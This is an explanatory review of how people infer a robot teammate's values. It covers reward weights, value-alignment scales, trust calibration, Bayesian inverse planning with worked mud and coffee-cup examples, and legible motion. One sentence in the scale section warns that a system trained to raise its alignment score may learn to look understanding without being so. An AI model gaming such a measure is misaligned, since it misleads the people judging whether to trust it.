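# How people infer a robot teammate's values while working with it

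## What it means to know a robot teammate's values

People who share a task with a robot form beliefs about what it is trying to achieve and what it will give up to achieve it. They use those beliefs to decide when to hand over a job, where to stand and when to step in. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people form these beliefs, how often the beliefs are right, and how they change a person's trust in the robot. Roboticists also study the reverse problem, in which a robot infers a person's aims from the person's actions. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats the two problems together. It notes that people, like robots, lack full knowledge of their partner, so they infer the robot's aims and choose their own actions accordingly.

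*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. While demonstrating, the person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and hitting nothing, and passes a nearby laptop sometimes closely and sometimes at a distance. When the robot later carries the cup alone, it reliably keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. A laptop owner who had seen only a few steady carries at the other end of the table might conclude that the robot is careful about spills in general, and leave the laptop open and unwatched beside its path. The robot would not be malfunctioning, but the owner would have credited it with a concern it never learned, and a spill could ruin the keyboard.

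People also underestimate what a robot has learned. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) imagine a household robot that several family members teach to set the table. On Monday, one of them teaches it where the utensils go. On Thursday, another corrects the position of the mug, and then the first teacher teaches the mug's position again. Each such mistake wastes only one lesson, but the wasted lessons add up. In simulation, teaching took about half as many rounds when the teacher knew exactly what the robot had learned as when the robot chose its own questions. Part of that advantage disappeared when four teachers took turns without seeing one another's lessons.

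### Values, goals, preferences and abilities

Researchers use the word "values" broadly. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) use a three-level hierarchy. Values, the most abstract level, are desirable end states or ways of behaving that guide an agent across situations, and some are more important than others. A goal is a concrete end state that an agent pursues within one task to serve one or more values. Preferences rank the available options according to those goals and values. For a person carrying the coffee, care for other people's belongings is a value, getting the cup to the far side of the table is a goal, and choosing the long way round over the short one expresses a preference.

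Hegemann and colleagues build on McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), who warn in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* that knowing a goal is not enough to know the values behind it. An observer can see which cup a robot reaches for without knowing what it would sacrifice to deliver that cup. Past choices can also mislead. In an example from Hegemann and colleagues, a digital assistant answers a lecturer's email from a student who wants a thesis extension after a family emergency. The lecturer has refused such requests before, for the sake of consistency. The assistant knows about those refusals but not the values behind them, so it refuses this request too. The lecturer would have granted it, because in a case this serious, care for the student outweighs consistency.

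McKinlay and colleagues found that the literature treats values, goals and preferences as interchangeable targets for alignment. Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on AI value alignment in which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. Robot experiments tend to use even narrower definitions. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and colleagues (2024) define value alignment as the degree to which the goals of person and robot match within a task. When an experiment of this kind reports that people understood a robot's values, it has usually shown that they understood a trade-off the robot made, such as speed against safety. Few robot experiments test whether people would understand values such as honesty or fairness equally well.

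A robot's abilities are also distinct from its values. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked people to predict whether a robot would succeed or fail at a task, which is a judgment about what the robot can do. Of the kinds of information the study tested, only an estimated success rate for the task significantly improved people's predictions, and with it they were right 61.9% of the time. A robot whose camera misses the laptop may follow the same path across the table as one whose planner ignores it, but better vision would fix only the first. Much of the difficulty in inferring a robot's values arises because an observer who sees a near miss has to work out whether the robot failed to see the object or ignored it.

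### A reward function with two features

Many robots in this research choose their actions with a reward function, a formula that gives a score to every possible way of doing the task. The robot then looks for the way with the highest score. Merker and colleagues use the common form, a weighted sum. Designers pick a set of features, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as speed or distance from an object, and each feature gets a number, its reward weight. For the coffee cup, with two features, the formula would be:

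reward = (speed weight × speed) + (clearance weight × clearance from the laptop)

Suppose the robot can take two routes, each scored from 0 to 10 on speed and clearance. The direct route scores 9 for speed and 2 for clearance, and the detour scores 5 for speed and 8 for clearance. With a weight of 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on clearance, the direct route totals 6.9 and the detour 5.9, so the robot takes the direct route past the laptop. If the weights are swapped, the direct route totals 4.1 and the detour 7.1, so the robot takes the detour. The routes tie when the weight on speed is 0.6.

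Only the proportions between the weights affect choices. Doubling both weights doubles every score and leaves every choice the same, so researchers fix the overall size of the weights in advance. Mirenzi and Admoni treat the weights as a vector and set its length to one. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses percentages that sum to 100.

A weight is a value only in a limited sense, since it involves no conviction or feeling. Saying that a robot "values" clearance means that clearance counts heavily in the formula that selects its movements. A feature that the designers left out of the formula has a weight of zero, even if the robot looks considerate.

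### Three sets of weights

A person working beside such a robot has their own weights, which describe the trade-off they want, and the robot has the weights in its reward function. The person also has a belief about the robot's weights, which may match neither set. The person understands the robot accurately when this belief matches the weights the robot uses. Perceived value alignment is the person's belief that the robot's weights match their own, and that belief can be strong but false.

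Suppose the laptop's owner wants 30% of the weight on speed and 70% on clearance. The cases come apart like this:

| Robot's actual weights (speed/clearance) | What the owner believes they are | Do owner and robot agree? | Is the belief accurate? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/70 | 30/70 | Yes | Yes | The owner lets the robot work |
| 70/30 | 70/30 | No | Yes | The owner moves the laptop first |
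| 70/30 | 30/70 | No | No | The owner leaves the laptop in harm's way |
| 30/70 | 70/30 | Yes | No | The owner guards a laptop that is in no danger |

An owner who weights two goals 30/70 will perceive full alignment if they believe the robot uses the same weights, whether or not it does. If the robot's weights are actually 70/30 and the owner knows this, they will perceive a mismatch and be much safer for it. A robot can therefore give its owner a good understanding of its values without creating a sense of shared values, or the reverse.

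Experiments differ in whether they define a set of true values. Yuan and colleagues give the user true values, let the robots estimate them during the task, and record what the user thinks the robots' current estimate is. The robots act on this estimate, so the user has to update their belief as the estimate changes. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) defines no true reward function. The person and the robot each have their own, so a mismatch is only a difference between partners. In both designs, a fair test of understanding compares the person's belief with the weights the robot is using at that moment, not the weights it ought to have.

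### How researchers measure the belief

The most direct way to measure what people think a robot values is to have them put numbers on it. Yuan and colleagues did this in the Scout Exploration Game, in which one person commands three simulated robot scouts. Participants set four sliders to show how much they thought the scouts cared about saving time, exploring the map, collecting resources and investigating suspicious devices. Moving one slider rescaled the others so that the total stayed at 100%. The researchers then compared rankings of the goals using Kendall's coefficient. This is calculated by subtracting the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give +1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings come out near 0. Four goals make six pairs, so a participant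 who swaps only two neighbouring goals scores (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A ranking leaves out how far apart the weights are, which can affect what the robot does. For the robot with 70% on speed and 30% on clearance, an owner who guesses 59/41 has the order right and gets a perfect coefficient of +1. But 59 is just below the changeover at 60, so this owner expects the detour, and the robot heads for the laptop. Another owner guesses 95/5, which is much further from the truth, and predicts the route correctly.

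Researchers can also test whether people can predict a robot's behaviour. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) told participants which features counted in three simulated domains, showed them demonstrations by the robot, and asked them to predict what it would do in new environments. Because the environments were new, participants could not pass by remembering what the robot did last time. However, participants were given the list of features, while someone whose laptop is near a robot has no such list and must first wonder whether the laptop counts at all.

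*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes four tests that together cover both problems. It was written for a planned experiment, so it defines the tests but reports no results. In one test, people describe in their own words what the robot takes into account and which factors matter more. In another, they get a list of features, some of them irrelevant, and select and weight the ones they think the robot uses. The score for both tests is the number of elements that appear in both the person's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If the robot weighs speed above clearance and a person answers "speed above noise", the two answers share one element (speed) out of five (three features and two rankings), for a score of 0.2.

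The other two tests concern behaviour. In one, people choose the best of several trajectories, and in the other they demonstrate the trajectory they think is best under the robot's reward function. Sanneman and Shah score the demonstration by regret, which is the reward lost by not picking the best action. The owner who demonstrates the detour to a robot with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 loses 6.9 − 5.9 = 1.0 points. Dividing this loss by the best possible reward and subtracting the result from one gives a score of 1 − 1.0/6.9, or about 0.86. An error lowers the score in proportion to the reward it loses, which suits a teammate better than a count of wrong answers. They combine several tests because the field has no standard one and a set lets researchers compare different kinds of answer. Elsewhere, when discussing how to explain a reward function, they caution that people who see and understand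 every weight may still be unable to turn the weights into an optimal plan.

People also reveal their beliefs about a robot when they take over from it. *MILE* (2025), a method for teaching robots from human interventions, uses the example of a robot that moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Whether a person intervenes depends partly on what they believe the robot will do next. Interventions happen during real work, so researchers can observe them without interrupting it with a questionnaire. But they are hard to interpret as evidence about values, because someone who grabs the arm may believe that the robot places no value on keeping the jar intact, or that it cannot stop in time.

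### The Perceived Value Alignment Scale

Researchers can measure a person's impression of a robot's values directly with a questionnaire. Until recently they wrote new questions for each study, which made results hard to compare, so Hegemann and colleagues built the Perceived Value Alignment Scale to replace them. They started with 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier research, reduced these to 274, and kept the 106 that seven experts rated as most relevant. Then 607 people rated the items after seeing one of six scenarios, which included a household robot, an autonomous car, and a medical care robot that enforces health goals against its patient's will. The care robot scenario involves a moral conflict, which experiments on speed and safety leave out.

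Factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, produced two groups. Hegemann and colleagues call them value understanding, with items such as "can put itself in my shoes", and value manifestation, with items such as "led me away from what I wanted". Data from a separate sample of 259 people supported this structure, and the final version has 13 items. The three levels of values, goals and preferences did not reappear as factors. People seem to judge partly separately whether a system understands what matters to them and whether its behaviour reflects it.

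People answer each item on a scale from 1 to 5. The eight understanding items are scored as answered. The five manifestation items are worded negatively, so the scorer subtracts each answer from 6. Each factor score is the average of its items, and the overall score is the average of the two factor scores. A robot that scores 4 on understanding and 2 on manifestation gets 3 overall, the same as a robot that scores 3 on both, so Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting both factor scores. They have no norms for what counts as a high score, so the scores are used to compare systems or versions.

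Scores on the scale change with a system's behavior. People who watched a car make a careful left turn rated it about 0.8 standard deviations higher on manifestation than people who watched a risky turn, but only 0.24 higher on understanding. Scores also correlate with trust, at 0.64 for manifestation and 0.60 for understanding. All of these results come from people who watched or read short scenes, and people who work with a robot for an afternoon may judge it differently.

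A high score cannot show that the robot shares the person's values, because the score comes only from the person's ratings and not from the robot's reward weights. Hegemann and colleagues state that the scale measures perception, since users cannot see a system's internal objectives and can only judge the behaviour they observe. A robot with 70/30 weights and a robot with 30/70 weights could behave identically on a table with no laptop, and should then receive identical ratings. Designers who train a system to raise its score may make the problem worse, because the system may learn to appear understanding without being so. Over-attribution, which means crediting a robot with values it does not have, would produce a high score.

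To check the belief, a person needs evidence from the robot. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study tests that resemble a driving examination. In one version, the tester picks informative situations and asks which action the robot's policy would take in each, and the robot passes only if every answer is optimal by the person's standard. In others, the tester queries the robot's weights directly or asks which of two trajectories it ranks higher. Hegemann and colleagues likewise recommend pairing their scale with behavioural measures when using it for training.

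### Trust, calibrated trust and overtrust

Beliefs about a robot's values matter largely because they affect trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard definition from the engineers John Lee and Katrina See, who define trust as the belief that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See add that trust guides reliance when it is impractical to understand the machine completely, as it is in most work with robots. Because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, the two can differ when someone has no time to check or no alternative.

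People can trust a robot too much or too little. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) call trust calibrated when a system is as trustworthy as a person perceives it to be. Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its abilities or aims justify, which leads to misuse. Too little trust leads people to leave a useful robot idle. Beltrão and colleagues treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign. Their evidence comes from surveys about facial recognition and biometric payments, where nobody worked alongside the system, but the same reasoning applies to robots.

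Much of the writing on calibration is about whether trust fits a system's capabilities. With a robot teammate, trust also has to fit its priorities, and the right level of trust can vary within a single task. An owner with calibrated trust in the coffee robot would hand it a full cup without worry but move the laptop before it sets off. An owner with moderate trust in everything the robot does would hover over the cup, which is safe, and leave the laptop at risk.

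## How people reason from a robot's actions to its priorities

The laptop's owner can't see the robot's reward weights, so has to infer them from what the robot does. An influential account holds that people do this by inverse planning, which means reasoning backwards from observed actions to the goals or reward weights that would have produced them. The robot uses its weights to choose a route, and an observer with a rough idea of how planning works can work out which weights would have made that route worth taking.

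Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, give the example of a robot that delivers packages over ground with patches of mud. The robot incurs a penalty for every step and an extra penalty for crossing mud. When it takes two extra steps to go around a patch, a person watching may infer that mud carries an extra penalty, but not how large the penalty is. Elsewhere, avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, and the robot goes straight through. The person can now infer that the mud penalty is equivalent to between two and four steps. In this example, it is equivalent to three.

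### The assumption that agents are efficient

The watcher has to assume that the robot doesn't waste steps. If it wandered at random, a detour around mud wouldn't show that it was avoiding the mud. Developmental psychologists call this assumption the principle of rational action, and even infants seem to rely on it. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes an experiment in which infants watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle until they were used to it. The experimenters then took the rectangle away. Infants looked longer when the small circle kept jumping than when it took a new, straight route, which suggests that the needless jump surprised them even though it was familiar.

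According to *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), one-year-olds interpret actions as directed at goals without any notion of a mind. They relate an action to an end state and to the obstacles in the way, and they expect the action to be the most efficient one available. The same principle later guides their reasoning about beliefs and desires. Liu and Spelke (2017) describe its mature form as the assumption that agents try to maximize rewards and minimize costs, given what they believe about the world.

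### The formula

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the principle into a calculation that they could compare with people's judgments, extending their earlier *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005). They wrote it for goals. With reward weights in place of goals, it becomes:

P(weights | action) ∝ P(action | weights) × P(weights)

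The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave to a set of weights before seeing the action. The middle term is the probability that a robot with those weights would take that action. Following Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the two for every set of weights under consideration, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one.

To fill in the middle term, the observer has to plan forwards on the robot's behalf. Baker and colleagues do not assume a perfect planner. They use a softmax rule, under which cheaper actions are more likely but no action is impossible:

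P(action | weights) = exp(−β × cost of the action) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best option, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost always picking the best option when β is high. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* uses a likelihood of the same exponential form for the reverse problem, in which a robot infers a person's reward function.

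### Working out the cost of mud

Let m be the number of extra steps the robot considers as bad as crossing the mud. Suppose the observer considers only three possibilities, m = 1, 3 or 5, thinks them equally likely, and sets β to 1. At the first patch, the robot can take a detour of 2 extra steps or cross the mud. If m were 1, the probability of the detour would be exp(−2) ÷ (exp(−2) + exp(−1)), which is 0.135 ÷ (0.135 + 0.368), or 0.269. The same calculation gives 0.731 for m = 3 and 0.953 for m = 5.

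Multiplying each by the prior of one third gives 0.090, 0.244 and 0.318, which total 0.651 before rounding. Dividing by that total gives new beliefs of 0.14, 0.37 and 0.49. These become the prior for the second patch, where the detour costs 4 and the robot crosses the mud. A robot with m = 1 would cross with probability exp(−1) ÷ (exp(−1) + exp(−4)), or 0.953. The table shows both updates, calculated from unrounded figures.

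| Cost of mud (m) | Starting belief | Probability of the two-step detour | Belief after the detour | Probability of refusing the four-step detour | Previous belief × probability | Belief after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.269 | 0.14 | 0.953 | 0.131 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.731 | 0.37 | 0.731 | 0.274 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.953 | 0.49 | 0.269 | 0.131 | 0.24 |

After the first observation, the observer wrongly leans towards m = 5. The detour is the better choice for both m = 3 and m = 5, but a robot with m = 5 would lose more by crossing and so would cross by mistake less often. After the second observation, the observer gives the true value, 3, about half the probability. The other two values keep a quarter each because the observer allows that either of the robot's choices might have been a mistake. An observer who expected a more reliable robot, with β at 2,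 would give the true value a probability of 0.77. One who expected a perfect planner would rule out m = 1 at the first patch and m = 5 at the second.

More evidence of the same kind does not always help. If the observer saw the two-step detour ten times and never saw the second patch, the formula would assign a 93% probability to m = 5. The formula counts each detour as another chance for the robot to choose the worse route by mistake, so ten detours in a row suggest a strong aversion to mud, even though the robot may just be good at picking the better route. Lee and colleagues' own model of a human learner avoids this problem because it treats all weights that fit a demonstration as equally plausible.

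### Why behaviour leaves the weights open

Any value of m between 2 and 4 would have produced both of the robot's choices. A robot with m = 2.1 and another with m = 3.9 would act the same at these two patches but choose differently at a patch with a three-step detour. Lee and colleagues define a demonstration's behaviour equivalence class as the set of reward functions under which the demonstration is still the best behaviour. Further observations can narrow the range of possible weights, but they seldom reduce it to a single value.

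Engineers meet the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program recovers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed because several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, every weight is zero, which makes all routes equally good and is therefore consistent with anything the robot does. Lee and colleagues rule this case out by fixing the overall size of the weights.

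An observer learns nothing about a robot's trade-offs from work that doesn't test them. On dry ground, a robot with m = 1 and a robot with m = 5 take the straight path with the same probability, so the observer multiplies every belief by the same number, and dividing by the total leaves the beliefs unchanged. Someone could watch a hundred dry deliveries and feel they knew the robot well, yet have no better idea of what it would do at a puddle than on the first day. Watching the robot in varied conditions is more useful than watching more deliveries in the same conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that when environments differ enough in where actions lead, a learned reward function will carry over to new environments even if the demonstrations never fully identify it.

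When the evidence fits more than one explanation, people's conclusions depend on their prior beliefs. Lee and colleagues assume that people start out believing the robot prefers to take fewer steps. Without that belief, the detour would be uninformative, since the robot might enjoy a longer route. A strong prior can also keep people at the wrong answer after they have seen the evidence. Suppose an observer begins 80% sure that mud hardly matters to a robot (m = 1) and splits the rest equally between 3 and 5. After both patches, the same arithmetic leaves them 72% sure of m = 1, so their best guess is still wrong even though they reasoned correctly.

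Some of these priors come from people's earlier work with the same system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although its accuracy differed between tasks. Within a task, they revised their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule prescribes, but about half as fast. These estimates were about accuracy, and people may revise beliefs about priorities at a different rate. If the rate were the same, the first detour would move those beliefs only to 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41.

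The formula also assumes that the agent knows what is in front of it. Baker and colleagues built their models for agents with a full view of their surroundings, but a delivery robot's camera can miss mud, just as the coffee robot's can miss a laptop. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the robot missed the second patch, and assumes that a robot that misses the mud always goes straight, then seeing it cross lowers the observer's belief in m = 5 from 0.49 to only 0.40, rather than to 0.24 as before.

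### Do people reason this way?

Baker and colleagues tested their account with animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, and paused the animation part-way to ask which goal the alien was heading for. The wall between the start and the goals was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. When the alien walked round a wall that had a gap, people thought it less likely to be heading for the goal just behind the gap, because it had not taken the short cut.

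Across 99 such animations, predictions from the best version of the model, which allowed the alien to change its goal occasionally, correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings. This is less impressive than it looks, because a crude rule that the alien's goal is whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96. The model and the rule made different predictions in a small group of trials where the latest moves fitted two goals equally well and only the earlier path favoured one of them. In those trials people rated the favoured goal nearly twice as likely as the other, as inverse planning predicts, whereas the crude rule predicts about equal ratings. In a second experiment, people saw a finished path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the model and 0.91 for the rule.

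Participants in the second experiment also heard that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go. The models fitted these participants' answers best with a lower β, meaning people treated the aliens as more erratic and inferred less from each move. Baker and colleagues suggest that the wording and the greater difficulty of the task both contributed. If they are right about the wording, telling people that a robot is unreliable would make them learn less from watching it, even when it behaves perfectly.

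These experiments had 16 participants each and tested inferences about goals, which are simpler than reward weights. The cover story also gave participants the assumption that the agent had a purpose and a list of possible purposes. The experiments therefore show that people can reason backwards from actions when the problem has been set up for them. Teaching studies, in which people learn a robot's weights from chosen examples, are closer to the mud problem.

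*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) extends the model to account for the agent's body, which the maze studies left out. The extended model matched people's judgments about an agent's preferred goal more closely than a standard task-and-motion planner did, under each of several cost functions. In one case, a two-handed action made two goals equally plausible, and people were undecided between them. Observers seem to judge effort by what the particular body can do. With an unfamiliar robot they may get this wrong, and take a reach that looks awkward as a sign of strong preference when the movement is easy for that arm.

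A teammate's actions also depend on who it is working with. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests leave out social context, even for actions people usually perform around others. In its experiments, people read short descriptions of two people doing something together and made systematic inferences about their desires, beliefs and relationship. The models could explain people's inferences about goals and costs only when they represented the relationship explicitly. All the characters were human, but a robot's actions can be ambiguous in the same way. A robot that takes a longer route may be avoiding mud or making room for a colleague, and a model that leaves out the colleague can consider only the first explanation.

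The assumption of efficiency is much weaker for a robot that is still learning, because some of its actions are trial and error. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) showed people robots at three stages of learning in two tasks. Observers' ratings of how fast a robot was learning followed its actual progress. Some thought it had an ordinary goal, such as pushing a box quickly, and others thought it was trying to find out about its environment. Some doubted that it had a goal at all. An observer who used only the formula would take a trial run through mud as evidence that the robot gives little weight to avoiding mud, but people evidently sometimes use other explanations, such as exploration.

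### The intentional stance

Inverse planning is a mathematical version of the intentional stance, one of three ways of predicting a thing's behavior that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished. The physical stance means applying the laws of nature. The design stance means relying on what the thing was built to do, as a driver does when expecting the brake pedal to slow the car. The intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. An engineer with access to the delivery robot's code can take the design stance and look up the penalty for crossing mud. A passer-by has little choice but to take the intentional stance and ask what the robot is trying to do.

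People readily take this stance towards robots, but how readily depends on how researchers ask. In *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017) showed 90 students pictures of a kitchen worker named Ellis, who was a person for one group and a humanoid robot for the other. The students rated how intentional eight behaviours were, from mopping the floor to burning a cake, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. About four in five ratings of possible causes did not differ significantly either.

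In five of the eight cases, students found a lasting disposition a more plausible cause of the person's behaviour than of the robot's. This hints that people may attribute a momentary goal to a robot more readily than a lasting value. However, the Swedish word for "disposition" in the questionnaire can also mean a personality trait, so students may have been reluctant only to give a robot a personality. In one case, Ellis lied about having cooked the dinner, which was plainly a moral matter. Students thought the robot had much less control over the lie than the person did.

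In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 106 people photographs of the humanoid robot iCub in 34 scenes. Each scene came with a mechanical explanation of what the robot was doing, such as calibration or a malfunction, and a mental one, such as desire or curiosity. People moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. On a scale from 0 (fully mechanical) to 100 (fully mental), the average was 40.73, and averages for individual scenes ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people with no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. None of the seven causes in Thellman and colleagues' study was a technical fault, which may be why their students treated the robot and the person so similarly.

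Other studies are similarly divided. In 2019 Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle compared how people explain the actions of robots and humans. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, cite that comparison as evidence that people spontaneously explain both in the same ways, such as by giving the agent's reasons and the background to them. By contrast, *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which areas linked to thinking about minds became active when people dealt with a human partner but not with a robot or a computer program. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke note in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* that researchers also differ widely in what they count as attributing a mental state and in how they measure it. Some of the disagreement may therefore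 come from the methods.

*The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) examined how people expect a robot to explain itself. When the expected explanations used human terms, they mostly concerned what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, and very few mentioned feeling or choice. Only two explicitly named something else the robot could have done. Inverse planning depends on such alternatives, since a detour is informative only when compared with the direct path. People may make this comparison without putting it into words, as they often do when they explain one another, but that would be hard to detect in a study that relies on what people say.

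### Literal belief or a convenient way to predict

None of these studies settles whether people who say that a robot "wants" to avoid mud mean it literally. Dennett held that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires helps to predict it, and that the definition leaves open whether the system really has them. Thellman and colleagues give the example of viewers who follow a cartoon in which Donald Duck is furious about stolen pancakes without believing that he exists. Marchesi and colleagues likewise suggest that people may treat robots only as if they had mental states. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same view of language models, and warns against treating the usefulness of such descriptions as evidence of real intentions.

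In *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, Datteri (2024) doubts that people can attribute a mental state to a robot and stay neutral about whether it is real. Datteri treats the attribution and the commitment to the state's reality as beliefs about the robot, with no sharp line between them. The paper then distinguishes positions an ordinary person might hold on the statement that a robot wants something. A realist thinks the robot really has the desire. A reductionist thinks something non-mental, such as a number in a program, makes the statement true. A fictionalist thinks the statement is true only within a story. An instrumentalist uses it to predict what the robot will do and does not have to believe it, much as people accept a premise for the sake of argument.

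Researchers also disagree about whether any of this affects prediction. Datteri quotes Thellman and Ziemke, who found no evidence that people's views on the reality of a robot's mental states change how well they predict it, and replies that the lack of evidence is a reason to investigate. The mud example partly supports Thellman and Ziemke. The robot's reward function contains a number for the mud penalty, so a belief that crossing mud is as bad for the robot as three extra steps is either true or false. A realist and an instrumentalist who agree on that number will predict the same behavior at the next patch.

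Two people who have seen a robot avoid mud may expect different things when it meets a new hazard, such as wet paint. Someone who believes that the robot dislikes getting dirty will probably expect it to steer round the paint, and may leave a freshly painted floor unguarded. Someone who regards "it avoids mud" as shorthand for one term in a formula has no reason to expect this. As Datteri's analysis would suggest, the two observers have attributed different things to the robot, but they had no occasion to notice while mud was the only hazard. Datteri found that few experiments in human-robot interaction are designed to ask people which of these things they believe.

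## Motion that shows where the robot is heading

The delivery robot that went round the mud chose its path only to reach its destination efficiently, so anything the path revealed to an observer was a by-product. A robot can also choose a path partly for what an observer will conclude from it. Nearly all the research on this concerns goals in the narrow sense, such as which of two cups an arm is reaching for. No one in the experiments below was asked what the robot would give up to reach its goal, and none of the experiments involves moral values.

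### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that legibility and predictability are separate properties and often conflict. Legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently from the robot's movement, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Roboticists had often assumed that predictable motion also makes a robot's intentions clear.

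Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference between legible and predictable motion to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but fall back on old habits in a diary. A friend who opened the diary would expect the everyday scrawl, so that style is predictable even if it is hard to read.

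If there is only one cup on the table, a robot arm that reaches straight for it moves as people expect and makes its goal clear. If two cups are close together, a straight reach for the right one starts almost the same way as a straight reach for the left one. Swinging the arm out to the right first will help people see which cup it is reaching for, though the motion will look odd to anyone who already knows.

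### Working out the goal from part of a path

To plan such a swing, the robot needs a model of what the observer will conclude from the part of the path they have seen. Dragan and Srinivasa use inverse planning again, with goals in place of reward weights and a cost that represents the observer's idea of efficient movement:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ [exp(−cost so far − lowest cost from here to the goal) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from the start to the goal)] × P(goal)

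The part in square brackets compares the best the robot can still do, given how it has started, with the best it could have done from the beginning. A goal becomes less probable when the observed movement would have been an inefficient way to start towards it. Strictly, the observer should sum over every way the robot might finish. That sum is hard to compute, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate it using only the most efficient one.

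*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) still uses this formula, with the length of the path as the cost. In a simple hypothetical example, the robot's hand starts at (0, 0), and two cups at (−3, 4) and (3, 4) are each 5 units away. The observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either cup. The hand then moves one unit straight towards the right cup, which leaves it 4 units from that cup and 4.82 from the left one. For the right cup, the distance travelled plus the distance remaining is 5, the same as the direct route, so the bracket equals exp(0), or 1. For the left cup, the total is 5.82, which is 0.82 longer than the direct route, so the bracket equals exp(−0.82), or 0.44. The probability of the right cup is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.44), or about 0.69.

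Now suppose the hand moves one unit sideways instead, to (1, 0). It is 4.47 units from the right cup and 5.66 from the left. Including the unit already travelled, the totals exceed the direct route by 0.47 and 1.66, so the brackets equal 0.62 and 0.19. The probability of the right cup is 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.19), or about 0.77. The observer is surer of the goal than after a direct step, even though the hand is further from the right cup, because a sideways step would be a much worse start towards the left cup. If the hand then goes straight to the right cup, its whole path is 5.47 units, about 9% longer than the direct one.

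| Distance travelled | Probability of the right cup, direct path | Probability of the right cup, sideways first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The sideways path is clearer only at the start. By the third unit, the direct path is clearer because it has brought the hand closer to the cup.

### The legibility score

An early answer is more useful to a teammate than a late one, so Dragan and Srinivasa score a whole path by a weighted average:

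legibility = sum of [P(true goal | path so far) × weight] ÷ sum of weights

The sums run over every moment of the movement, and each moment is typically weighted by the time remaining, so the earliest moments count most. A rough calculation with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the four rows of the table gives about 0.83 for the direct path and 0.86 for the sideways one.

The planner starts from the most predictable path and gradually bends it in whichever direction raises the legibility score. This process produces exaggeration, a standard technique in animation, although nobody programmed it in. The closer together the goals are, the more the path has to bend. When the true goal is the middle of three, the straight path is the most legible because bending to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal.

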